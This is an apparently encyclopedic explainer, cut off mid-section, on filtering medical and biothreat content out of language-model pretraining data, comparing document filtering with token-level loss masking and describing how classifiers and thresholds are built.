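# Removing targeted content from a language model during pretraining

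## What it means to remove content during pretraining

A large language model is a program that continues text. It gets most of its abilities from pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which it learns to predict billions or trillions of words, mostly from the web. Later, much shorter stages teach it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and decline certain requests. The pretraining text covers nearly everything people write about, including things a developer does not want the model to learn, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious or what a stranger's account number is. Removing content during pretraining means acting on that text before or while the model trains on it, so that the model does not learn the unwanted part in the first place.

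### How a model learns from text

A piece of software called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. At each position the model takes in the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. Training compares those probabilities with the token that really does come next. The usual yardstick is the cross-entropy loss, which for a text of *N* tokens is

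$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})$$

Here *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct token *t<sub>i</sub>*, given all the tokens before it. The loss is almost zero when *p* is close to 1 and becomes large as *p* approaches 0.

Suppose a text runs "the nurse will insert the catheter", that each word is one token, and that we score only the last three. The model gives "insert" a probability of 0.25, "the" 0.50 and "catheter" 0.01. With natural logarithms the three losses are 1.39, 0.69 and 4.61, and their mean is 2.23. If further training lifts "catheter" to 0.10, its loss falls to 2.30 and the mean to 1.46. More than two thirds of the original loss came from the one medical word. (Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the mean loss: about 9.3 before the extra training and 4.3 after it.)

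Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model reads a stretch of text and produces its probabilities. In the backward pass, the training program works out how a small change to each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model, also called weights) would affect the loss. An optimiser then shifts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

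Every token in the corpus is used in two ways. It is a target, which the model has to predict and whose loss changes the weights, and it is context for predicting later tokens. A model that never has to predict medical words is not directly trained to produce them, but if they still appear in its context, it may learn something about them from the surrounding words. The removal methods differ mainly in which of these two uses they remove.

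A model can learn a capability from very little text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI. Its training documents were in English and only occasionally contained short passages of French, but researchers could prompt the model to produce basic French. Removing every document labeled "French" would have left those passages in the training data.

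### Forget set and retain set

The terms "forget set" and "retain set" come from research on deleting data from trained models. In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) write the training data as *D* and the forget set, the part whose influence should be removed, as *S*. The retain set is the rest of *D*. For removal during pretraining, the forget set is the text, or the individual tokens, carrying the content the model should not learn. The retain set is all the other training text, and the model should learn its content as well as it would have without filtering. Rathi and Radford apply "forget" and "retain" to capabilities, so that medicine is "forget" and biology is "retain". The two usages are compatible as long as the text that teaches a capability can be found.

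In practice, nobody has a list of the true forget set, so a classifier, usually a small language model, predicts which tokens belong to it. Flagged tokens are the ones the classifier assigns to the forget set, correctly or not.

### Three aims that need different things

Developers remove content for several reasons, and a method that serves one of them can be useless for another.

The aim that matters most for safety is to remove a capability, so that the model cannot do something, such as give sound clinical advice, no matter which documents would have taught it. Deleting a handful of examples does not achieve this. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate why with a toy dataset of shapes. A new model trained without two of the circles and a star still gets the circles right, because plenty of other circles remain, but it may well fail on the star. A fact about antibiotics is like the circles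 in this example, because thousands of pages repeat it and removing one page does not remove the fact. The target is therefore a model trained without *any* of the examples that carry the capability, and the forget set has to be close to complete.

Preventing verbatim memorisation is a narrower goal. The model may know what a passage is about but should not be able to recite it, typically because the passage is under copyright. A standard definition, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from earlier work by Feldman, measures memorisation of an example as the probability that a model trained on all the data gets it right, minus the probability that a model trained on the same data without that example does. Unusual, one-off examples score high, and common ones score near zero. Preventing memorisation can leave the knowledge fully intact. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments in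 which a model stopped producing the exact sentence targeted for removal but still produced paraphrases with the same content. That might be fine if the concern is copying, but it is a failure if the concern is weapons.

Developers may also want to remove a person's details while keeping the skill that the surrounding text teaches. Much of the early work on deletion was a response to Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation, the "right to erasure". Machine-learning researchers often read that article as covering trained models as well as stored records, but Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that lawyers have not settled the question. In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of removal by planting a hundred invented usernames, account IDs and similar values in computer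 code and training models on it. They then gave an attacker roughly the first three quarters of each value and 128 attempts at the rest. The attacker recovered 97% of the values after ordinary pretraining and 2% after training with the most aggressive version of their method, which avoids training on stretches of text to which a public model assigns low probability. They also measured how well the models handled the code, since the method is meant to preserve that skill.

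The same method would do little to remove medical knowledge, because a model can predict an unseen textbook description of pneumonia much better than an unseen account number. Tyagi and colleagues say that an email address that already appears in public datasets may be sensitive but is not private by their definition, so their method does not target it.

*Revisiting the Past* (2025) separates concept-level unlearning, which targets a subject, from data-level unlearning, which targets particular training examples. Triantafillou and colleagues think these labels are too loose because they leave it unclear whether "data" and "concept" describe what goes into the procedure or what comes out. Removing a set of documents can have no effect, erase only those documents, or erase a whole subject, depending on what else is in the corpus. They propose defining each goal by the model it should match.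 Under this definition, if the forget set contains every training example of a subject, deleting the examples and deleting the subject are the same thing. Developers who filter data before training are trying to get close to this case, and how close they get depends on how much the classifier misses.

### Why developers act this early

The more familiar safeguards come after pretraining. Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. Unlearning changes a model so that it loses particular knowledge, or appears to. Both start from weights that already hold the knowledge, and people have recovered it from both kinds of model with cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaks") or a little more training.

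*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) surveys attempts to make such safeguards survive tampering and concludes that attackers can consistently undo them within several hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of text), often fewer. It quotes a likely reason from Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning tends to add a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath. The problem is worst for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain. A company that keeps its weights private can also screen the model's inputs and outputs, though Rathi and Radford note that jailbreaks have gotten past those screens too.

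Knowledge can't be deleted from a trained model like an entry from a database, because each piece is spread over parameters that also serve other purposes. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, observes that true removal often means changing all of the parameters, which is hard to do at scale and may damage the model, and that many methods settle for blocking the outputs instead. The clean way to remove data is to train a new model without it. This is often prohibitively expensive for a large model, so it is cheaper to decide what to leave out before the first training run.

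Removing content during pretraining also has limits. Bogen and colleagues stress that leaving data out doesn't guarantee what a model will or won't output, because models generalise. For example, a model that never saw a picture of Spiderman could still draw something very like him. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge but could still use it when it was included in the prompt or retrieved by a search tool.

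### The three operations

Once a classifier has labelled the text, a developer can do one of three things with it:

- Document filtering drops every document judged to belong to the forget set, so that the model neither predicts nor sees any of it.
- Loss masking leaves the flagged tokens in the text as context but never trains the model to predict them.
- Placeholder replacement swaps each flagged token for a special blank token and masks the loss there too, so that the model sees only that something was there.

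Rathi and Radford call placeholder replacement "removal". Loss masking and placeholder replacement are both forms of token filtering, because they act only on flagged tokens and keep the rest of the document.

### The medical test bed

Most of the evidence on token filtering comes from one set of experiments by Rathi and Radford. They tested whether filtering could keep a model from learning dangerous content, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. The model mainly had to retain biology, which is the subject closest to medicine and so the first that imprecise filtering would damage. Filtering that removes cell biology along with medical knowledge is easy but not very useful.

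The researchers had to define medical content by hand, and they based the definition mostly on the topics in standard medical exams. It includes symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, medical devices, human physiology, virology, immunology and neurology. It excludes psychiatry, public health and epidemiology, pregnancy and childcare, health policy and non-medical biochemistry. Some of these choices would seem odd to a doctor. Because the filter and the exams define medicine in the same way, a filtered model can keep a good deal of knowledge that a doctor would call medical without it affecting the exam scores.

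The training text was FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages selected for educational value. Rathi and Radford first tried the general version, FineWeb, but even their largest models did poorly on the relevant tests, and filtering cannot be shown to remove an ability that the unfiltered model never had.

They trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using a modernised version of the GPT-2 design. At each size they compared an unfiltered baseline with models trained under document filtering, loss masking and placeholder replacement. Each run was "compute-optimal", meaning that the amount of text was matched to the model's size to get the lowest loss for a given amount of computation. The rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 1.2 billion tokens for the smallest model and 36 billion for the largest. For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues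 trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, about 80 per parameter.

Rathi and Radford then measured the models in three ways.

| Evaluation | Medicine, which should get worse | What should stay the same | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on text | PubMed articles | bioRxiv articles for biology; arXiv and PhilPapers for other subjects | All sizes |
| Multiple choice | MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams), MedQA-USMLE (US licensing questions), six medical categories of MMLU | Biology, other science and non-science categories of MMLU | 1.8B, after training on question formats |
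| Free response | HealthSearchQA, common health questions from consumers | Alpaca, general instructions with the medical ones taken out | 1.8B, after chat training |

MMLU is a large collection of exam questions across many academic subjects. Loss on text takes the least compute to measure and is the only one of these measures that works for small models, but Rathi and Radford concede that it favours loss masking, which intervenes directly on the loss. A model could have a high loss on medical prose and still pick the right drug from a list of four. So they added the questions, which the models needed extra training to answer. Training on about 122,000 multiple-choice examples raised accuracy on held-out questions of the same kind from 0.23, roughly chance with four options, to 0.66. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each free response was relevant, coherent and factually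 correct. It judged correctness in isolation, so a true statement that did not answer the question could still be marked correct.

### What a stand-in can and cannot show

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a proxy because they did not have the resources to train models large enough to show real dangerous capabilities. A small model fails a bioweapons test with or without filtering, but it does have measurable medical knowledge. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), from EPFL, uses the same pairing of medicine and biology for similar reasons. Medicine depends heavily on knowledge, can be measured in models of up to about a billion parameters, and is close enough to biology that biology can be used to check for damage. *DETER* tests the approach independently, but on models no larger than Rathi and Radford's.

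O'Brien and colleagues got closer to the real concern. Their models were big enough to score 50% on WMDP-Bio, a four-option multiple-choice test of biology related to biological weapons, where guessing gives 25%. The test is still a proxy, because its questions are harmless by design. O'Brien and colleagues also filtered only whole documents.

Results from removing medical content may not carry over to other topics, because medicine is a large subject with a recognisable vocabulary. Rathi and Radford's document classifier marked 18% of FineWeb-Edu documents as medical, whereas the stricter filter of O'Brien and colleagues, which they designed to remove too much rather than too little, removed about 8% of their main pretraining documents. Removing a smaller topic discards less text, but there are also fewer examples from which to build a classifier. Rathi and Radford also used labelling models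 far more capable than the ones they were training, an advantage that a frontier company does not have when it trains its next model.

Skills are harder to target than facts. The classifier in these experiments identifies tokens *about* medicine, on the assumption that these tokens make a model good at medicine, though Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some influential text may not look medical. The assumption seems reasonable for a subject that consists largely of facts, but it is weaker for a skill like breaking into computer systems, which draws on ordinary programming ability. Triantafillou and colleagues point out more generally that some capabilities arise from so many different examples that no natural forget set exists for them.

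Medicine and biology are separate topics, but the border that worries developers often falls within a single topic, where the same page of virology can help both a vaccine researcher and someone who intends harm. Rathi and Radford say that filtering is hard to get right for such dual-use material, and developers can't work out where to draw that border from a good result on medicine.

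## Choosing between whole documents and single tokens

Developers usually filter training text one document at a time. A classifier scores each web page, paper or book as a whole, and the filter drops it if the score is above a threshold. Token filtering can remove a single sentence and leave the paragraphs around it, but it requires more detailed labels and changes to the training code.

### Document filtering in practice

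O'Brien and colleagues describe their document filter for weapons-related biology in unusual detail. It has two stages, one that uses little compute and one that is more careful.

The low-compute stage uses a list of keywords. The researchers started with papers on the unwanted topics that experts had collected for the WMDP-Bio test. They gave 15,231 of these papers to Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model from Meta, and prompted it to pick out scientific terms that rarely appear in general text. They then used the same model to check that each term was relevant to biological risk on its own. To remove terms that were too common in ordinary biology, they kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in papers on the unwanted topics. This left 6,178 terms, including specific ones such as "filoviruses" and "viral assembly" and broader ones such as "bioinformatics".

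A program searches every training document for these terms. A document with fewer than two of them stays in the training data without further checks, and about 92% of documents passed this way. The rest go to a second stage, which uses ModernBERT-Large, a small language model. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents to distinguish the unwanted topics from everything else. It scores each document, and those above a threshold are removed.

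The keyword search runs on ordinary processors and takes very little compute, but it flags many harmless documents. On a test set of scientific papers, it caught 98% of the unwanted papers (its recall), but only 58% of the papers it flagged were unwanted (its precision). Precision fell to 44% when the researchers added web pages to the test. The second stage uses a classifier to identify the harmless documents among those flagged, so that they can be kept. Because the classifier reads only flagged documents, building and running the whole pipeline took 0.83% of the compute used to train the model, and about half of that was used to generate training documents for the classifier. If the classifier had read every document, it alone would have used roughly 2 or 3%.

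O'Brien and colleagues also tried a stricter version that skips the classifier and drops every document the keyword list flags. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.36% of those in "annealing", the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more instructional and specialist text. With the classifier, the share removed from annealing fell to 4.96%, even with a low threshold of 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. At a threshold of 0.5, the shares removed were only 0.94% of the main documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents.

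All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones repeated a little of the remaining text. The researchers then tested them on two cleaned-up versions of WMDP-Bio, because the original is easy to game (always choosing the longest answer scores 46%). One version leaves out questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. The other, the "cloze" version, hides the list of options and checks which answer the model finds most probable. Guessing gives 25% on both. These are the scores before anyone tried to attack the models:

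| Filter in main pretraining | Filter in annealing | Biothreat, multiple choice | Biothreat, cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Keywords only | Keywords only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Keywords only | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |
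| Keywords and classifier | Keywords only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% | 56.2% |

Every filtered model scores at or near chance on the cloze questions but 9 to 12 points above chance on the multiple-choice questions. That margin could come from leftover knowledge, general biology, or skill at spotting a likely answer. Filtering barely lowers the general scores. The strictest filter lowers the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and MMLU includes some biology and virology. The apparent gains in the last column come almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. There is no obvious reason why removing virology should help with that, so the gains probably reflect random differences between training runs.

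The strict and careful filters led to similar biothreat scores. This is encouraging for document filtering, because the careful filter removes far less data.

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic report a weaker effect. They scored every document for harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, dropped those above a threshold and trained new models on the rest. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models in each pair had the same number of examples. Filtering lowered accuracy on the harmful questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is again 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance. By the same measure, the strictest filter of O'Brien and colleagues removed about 42% on multiple-choice questions and all of it on cloze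 questions. The two studies used different models, data and questions, so the filters may not explain the gap between their results.

Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, prose or code, while the results for mathematics were noisy. Of their six classifiers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model prompted with a description of harmful content, did best in preliminary tests. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used a smaller classifier and tried adding Sonnet as a second step. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the harmful questions than the model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that the artificial documents in their preliminary tests were too unlike real web pages. A document classifier can therefore do very well on a test set and still fail as a filter, so testing it as a filter requires training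 a model on the data it has filtered.

### What developers filter in 2026

According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most pretraining still relies on simple rules, such as blocking particular web addresses or explicit profanity, which remove only a small amount of harmful content.

A recent example is Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists the safety steps the company took with its 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining text: it removed duplicates to limit memorisation, filtered out sexual and other "not safe for work" content, and scrubbed sensitive personal information. The company left detection tailored to individual harms for future training runs. Scrubbing a person's details from a page while keeping the rest is a form of filtering below the document level. Developers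 accept it because they would not discard a whole page over one phone number.

Outsiders can rarely tell how well developers' filtering works. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering harmful content, but none said precisely what they filtered, how, how much, or how they checked the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that model cards, the descriptions developers publish alongside their models, often leave out the amount of data filtered and the compute spent on filtering. These omissions make it hard to compare one developer's filter with another's.

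### Why a document can be too large a unit

One argument for removing units smaller than a document is that models learn from fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from snippets in English pages. Rathi and Radford also point to work by Grosse and colleagues (2023) on influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one training example had counted for slightly more or less. Researchers usually treat a whole document as the example, but Grosse and colleagues did the calculation for single tokens and found that influence on a given output can vary a great deal between tokens in the same document. If a few tokens account for most of a page's influence, dropping the whole page needlessly discards the rest of its text.

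A document mostly about something else can also contain a little of the targeted content. Rathi and Radford print one such page, about hydroponic farming, as a random example from their classifier's training data. It praises the technique for saving water, mentions in passing that a sterile growing environment avoids *E. coli* and salmonella, and then discusses energy use. A document filter has to either keep the whole page, including the remark about food poisoning, or remove all of it.

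Removing whole documents and removing single tokens give almost the same result if the unwanted content sits in a small number of documents that contain little else. Medical content is spread more widely. When Rathi and Radford ran their token classifier over FineWeb-Edu, only about 23% of documents had no medical tokens, about 40% had some but no more than a tenth, and about 37% were more than a tenth medical.

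The document classifier flagged 18% of documents, but the token-labelling procedure marked only half of the tokens in them as medical. Dropping these documents therefore removes roughly one harmless token for every medical one. That ratio depends on the accuracy of the token labels, which a machine produced and the researchers describe as noisy. Even so, the loss of harmless text is hard to attribute to labelling error, because a page about a disease normally contains history, geography, ordinary biology and plain connecting prose.

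### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, with medical content spread in the proportions just given, 230 documents contain no medical tokens, 400 contain a few, and 370 are more than a tenth medical. We assume that the 180 documents the document classifier flags all belong to this last group.

The published figures do not settle how medical each group is on average, except for the flagged documents, which are half medical. For the sake of the example, say that the 400 lightly medical documents average 3% and that the 190 unflagged documents in the top group average 20%. The medical tokens then add up as follows:

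$$180 \times 500 + 190 \times 200 + 400 \times 30 = 90{,}000 + 38{,}000 + 12{,}000 = 140{,}000$$

If the token filter has 90% precision and 90% recall, it flags 140,000 tokens, of which 126,000 are medical. These rates are close to the accuracy Rathi and Radford report for their best token classifier on web pages, an F1 score of 0.894 (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with 1 as a perfect score).

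| Filter | Tokens removed | Harmless tokens wrongly removed | Medical tokens wrongly kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the 180 flagged documents | 180,000 | 90,000 | 50,000 |
| Drop all 370 documents that are more than a tenth medical | 370,000 | 242,000 | 12,000 |
| Remove flagged tokens only | 140,000 | 14,000 | 14,000 |

The ordinary document filter leaves more than a third of the medical tokens in the training data. Lowering its threshold fixes that but also removes nearly a quarter of a million harmless tokens, about seventeen times as many as the token filter removes for a similar amount of leakage. No threshold avoids this tradeoff, because a document filter must keep or remove a whole page even when only one-fifth of it is medical.

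A developer with plenty of spare text could replace the lost tokens with text from elsewhere, as Chen and colleagues did. But the lost tokens come from pages that mention medicine, so many of them will be about biology and chemistry, and adding unrelated text does not restore that knowledge. In the annealing stage, O'Brien and colleagues filled the gaps with documents that the keyword list had flagged and the classifier had then cleared, which kept the share of scientific text roughly constant. This method needs enough such documents, and they become harder to find as developers run short of good text. Rathi and Radford expect the precision of token filtering to matter most in that situation.

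### Testing the two units against each other

Token counts do not show what a model learns from the tokens. A model might learn most of its biology from the pages that a document filter keeps, in which case the waste would be harmless. Rathi and Radford tested this by filtering the same corpus with a document classifier and a token classifier at a range of thresholds, so that each filter removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They trained a new model with 521 million parameters at each setting.

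They measured every model's loss on medical text and on biology text. They tested each type of filter at a range of settings, because a difference between a single token filter and a single document filter might just have come from one having a better threshold. Among models that were equally bad at medicine, the token-filtered ones consistently had lower biology loss. The researchers call this a Pareto improvement, meaning that token filtering does better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

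The document filter seems to have done worse than the token filter because it had to keep or remove whole documents, not because its classifier was weak. Both classifiers used the same underlying language model, and the document classifier had the higher F1 score, 0.941 against 0.894. The two scores measure different tasks, so they are not strictly comparable, but the document classifier did recognise medical documents very well.

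The sweep was limited to one model size and one subject, and it measured only loss on text, which favours loss masking. Rathi and Radford also compared document and token filtering at other model sizes and with exam questions, and token filtering was still better at removing medicine. Biology is the neighbouring subject most likely to appear in the same documents as medicine, so the benefit of precision should be close to its largest here. A document filter for medicine does little damage to more distant subjects, such as law or literature.

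### When to drop whole documents anyway

Document filtering is much easier to run than token filtering. It happens before training starts and leaves an ordinary dataset that any training program can use without changes. Token filtering requires a label for every token, and these labels must be kept for the training run and work with only one tokenizer. Rathi and Radford had to relabel their data because the model that helped them label tokens used a different tokenizer from the models they were training. A document label still applies if the tokenizer changes, and a person can check it by reading the document.

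Document labels are also easier to get than token labels. Experts have already sorted papers for some dangerous subjects, as they did for WMDP-Bio, and a language model can generate more examples, but nobody has a comparable set of labelled tokens. Rathi and Radford found that a token classifier can learn from document labels and perform only slightly worse, which reduces this advantage.

Filtering whole documents makes most sense when the unwanted subject appears mainly in specialist texts, because dropping a document removes everything in it. Suppose that all the unwanted content in the million tokens above were in 20 papers, each 95% about the subject. Dropping the papers would remove all the unwanted tokens, along with 1,000 harmless ones. The token filter with 90% recall would keep most of those harmless tokens but leave 1,900 unwanted ones in the training data, all from the papers that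 a developer most wants to remove.

Detailed knowledge of how to modify a virus may be close to this case. O'Brien and colleagues think it plausible that most of it comes from scientific papers, although they also trained their classifier on papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles in case it appeared in other forms. Their near-chance cloze scores suggest that filtering whole documents catches most of what matters there. However, their keyword rule lets through any page with only one listed term, a kind of fragment that token filtering is meant to catch, and their multiple-choice scores are consistent with some leakage. Computer hacking is probably at the other extreme. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether filtering can limit a capability so closely intertwined with defensive security work.

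A developer could combine the two methods, removing whole papers that are almost entirely about the unwanted subject and using a token filter to remove passing mentions from the rest of the corpus. For now, document filtering also has the advantage of having worked in a model with 6.9 billion parameters, while Rathi and Radford's largest token-filtered model had 1.8 billion.

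## Labelling the tokens and setting the threshold

To label every token in the training text, a developer writes a description of the unwanted subject, uses it to label some examples, and trains a classifier on them. The developer then chooses a threshold, the score above which the filter acts on a token.

### Writing the definition

Rathi and Radford based their definition of medicine on information that would be useful in a clinic. Besides the exam topics already described, it includes the pharmaceutical industry and medical genetics, and it excludes topics such as cosmetic surgery, meditation and casual mentions of body parts. The lists of included and excluded topics go into the prompts of the language models that do the first round of labelling, so a topic on the wrong list is mislabelled throughout the corpus.

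Almost any definition would correctly classify a page about treating pneumonia or one about tax law. Most hard cases lie between medicine and biology. Under this definition, a sentence about how a virus enters a human cell is medical because virology is on the list, but a sentence about how a cell copies its DNA is not. Taking virology off the list would let the model learn some more biology, but also more about infectious disease. How much biology the model loses therefore depends heavily on where the developer draws the line between the two fields.

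Real passages often mix content that the definition includes with content that it excludes. One of Rathi and Radford's examples is a news item from Syria about leishmaniasis, a disease that sand flies transmit. The item describes skin sores, which the definition includes as disease, but it also explains that poor waste management is spreading the disease, which the definition excludes as public health. Another example summarises a simulation of how to divide limited resources between two vaccines, which is epidemiology with some immunology.

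Glarou and Jaggi reused this definition but gave their labelling model, Qwen3-30B, five classes to choose from: medical, veterinary, molecular biology, organismal biology and other. The extra classes keep animal medicine and both kinds of biology out of the medical class. They also told the model to judge a document's subject rather than its vocabulary, and took the majority vote of five answers. On 300 documents that the researchers had labelled by hand, the model's F1 score was 0.89, so even a capable model with a detailed definition disagreed with the researchers about some documents.

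### Labelling tokens with a sparse autoencoder

With no ready-made set of labelled tokens to learn from, Rathi and Radford got theirs from the internal workings of an existing language model.

As a language model reads, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rewrite the list as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary:

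$$x \approx b + \sum_{j} f_j(x)\, d_j$$

Here *x* is the list of activations for one token, *b* is a constant, *d<sub>j</sub>* is the pattern of activations that corresponds to feature *j*, and *f<sub>j</sub>(x)* is how strongly that feature is active. Training pushes most of the *f<sub>j</sub>(x)* to zero, so only a few features are active on any token. As a result, many features correspond to a recognisable theme, such as French text or legal citations.

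Rathi and Radford used a ready-made autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google with about 9 billion parameters. The autoencoder has about 16,000 features and takes the model's activations at layer 31 as input. Later layers gave better features for this task, perhaps because the model separates medicine from biology more clearly there.

To find the medical features, the researchers had the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku write a short description of each feature. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether each description was medical under the written definition. They also scored how well each description fitted its feature and discarded features that scored below 0.9, which left 600 medical features.

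They then labelled tokens in two steps:

1. A token is medical if at least two medical features are active on it at four or more standard deviations above their mean.
2. A token next to a medical token is also medical if at least one medical feature is active on it at all. This step repeats until no more labels change.

The first step requires two active features to reduce labelling errors caused by broad features and wrong descriptions. One feature covers research on a single drug, Galafold, but another has the much broader description "references to health and medical information". A biochemistry term can strongly activate a broad health feature without being medical under the definition. Some of the automatic descriptions are also wrong, so a token can activate a feature described as medical without having anything to do with medicine.

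The second step extends the label from keywords to phrases. Suppose that in "the nurse will insert the catheter", two medical features are far above their means on "catheter", so the first step labels it. One medical feature is weakly active on the "the" before it, so that word gets the label too. "Insert" is now next to a labelled token, so it also gets the label if a medical feature is weakly active on it. If no medical feature is active on "will", the labelling stops there, and the labelled phrase is "insert the catheter". Rathi and Radford give this phrase as an example of what they want to catch.

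Labelling a common word such as "the" carries less risk in filtering than in unlearning. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) want to avoid labelling "structural" tokens (function words, punctuation and stock phrasing) when unlearning, because penalising a trained model for producing them can damage its general command of language. Filtering only skips one of the many occasions on which the model would have practised predicting "the".

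Rathi and Radford chose the settings, such as the four standard deviations, mostly by looking at the results. They describe the labels as noisy in systematic ways, so they did not want a classifier that reproduced them perfectly. They hoped a classifier trained on millions of labels would learn the general pattern and ignore many of the errors.

### A classifier small enough to run on everything

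The autoencoder labelled only a sample of 128,000 documents. About three quarters were academic papers and other texts from sources such as PubMed, arXiv, Project Gutenberg and a philosophy encyclopedia. The rest were web pages from FineWeb-Edu.

Labelling the whole corpus this way would have taken too much compute. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about six. Running Gemma over the corpus would therefore take roughly 18 billion operations per token, compared with 11 billion for training Rathi and Radford's largest model. Earlier research had also found that sparse autoencoders are less accurate classifiers than simple linear probes.

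Rathi and Radford therefore trained a probe to do the labelling. A probe takes a model's internal representation of a token, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight, and adds up the results to get a score. They adjusted only these weights, not the underlying model, so that the probe would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the noisy labels. They trained it on 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical.

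The underlying model needs to use the words on both sides of a token. In "the virus spread through the office before anyone had updated the software", the words before "virus" do not show whether it infects people or computers. An ordinary language model reads from left to right, so its representation of "virus" cannot depend on the word "software". Rathi and Radford trained two small models, one reading forwards and the other backwards, and gave the probe both representations of each token.

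They compared this design with existing models that also use context from both sides. The validation set has the same mixture of papers and web pages as the training data, while the test set has only web pages, the kind of text the filter has to label.

| Model under the probe | Parameters | F1, validation | F1, web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT-large, an existing general model | 395M | 0.794 | 0.812 |
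| Small RoBERTa-style model, trained on FineWeb-Edu | 65M | 0.808 | 0.834 |
| Forward and backward pair | 61M each | 0.830 | 0.880 |
| The same pair, with half its training text from PubMed | 61M each | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| Larger pair | 113M each | 0.844 | 0.885 |
| Largest pair, used for the main experiments | 224M each | 0.856 | 0.894 |

The biggest improvement came from switching to the pair of forward and backward models. Rathi and Radford also credit training on text from the subject, but the evidence for this is weak. Adding PubMed raised the validation score by 0.004 and lowered the web score by 0.003. SciBERT and BioLinkBERT, off-the-shelf models trained on scientific or biomedical text, did worse than ModernBERT.

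To test whether a higher F1 score led to better filtering, the researchers filtered the corpus with each classifier and trained models of up to 521 million parameters on the results. They set every threshold to flag exactly 20% of tokens, so the classifiers differed only in which tokens they chose. The more accurate classifiers generally gave a better balance between removing medical knowledge and keeping everything else.

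Rathi and Radford say that the classifier uses a small fraction of pretraining compute. By the same rule of thumb, labelling a token with the largest pair takes about 8% of the compute needed to train their 1.8-billion-parameter model on it. Training the pair takes a one-off amount of compute equal to about 12% of that model's training run. This overhead is noticeable for a model of that size, but for a model with 100 billion parameters, the labelling would take only about 0.15% of the training compute.

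### Training with coarser or weaker labels

An existing sparse autoencoder may not have enough features for a specialised subject, such as one branch of weapons research. Rathi and Radford therefore tested whether the classifier needs token-level labels. They had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents, and gave each token the label of the sentence or document containing it. With document labels, every "the" in a medical paper is labelled medical during training.

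The resulting classifiers were only slightly worse at matching the autoencoder's token labels. This probably works because "the" also appears often in non-medical documents, so the probe learns little from it, whereas "catheter" appears almost entirely in medical ones. Models trained on text filtered with these classifiers lost nearly as much medical capability for the same loss of other capabilities, but the gap widened as the models grew.

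Rathi and Radford also tested labels from a weak model. They trained probes on a pair of 13-million-parameter models and used them to label new text, then trained a probe on the 224-million-parameter pair using only those labels. The stronger classifier was more accurate than the weak one at labelling tokens, a result known as weak-to-strong generalisation, but it was consistently worse at labelling documents. Rathi and Radford do not explain the difference. One possible reason is that a set of documents provides far fewer labels than the tokens inside them, so errors have less opportunity to average out.

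This result is encouraging for frontier companies, which have no stronger model to label their data. But the test used small models and a subject with a distinctive vocabulary, so it does not show that a classifier could recover from a weak labeller's mistakes about, for example, which virology is dangerous.

### Precision, recall and the threshold

The classifier's scores run from 0 to 1, and moving the threshold trades precision (the share of flagged tokens that really are medical) against recall (the share of medical tokens that the filter flags). The F1 score combines the two as follows:

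$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Take 10,000 tokens, of which 1,400 are medical. The numbers below are invented, but they show what typically happens as the threshold falls.

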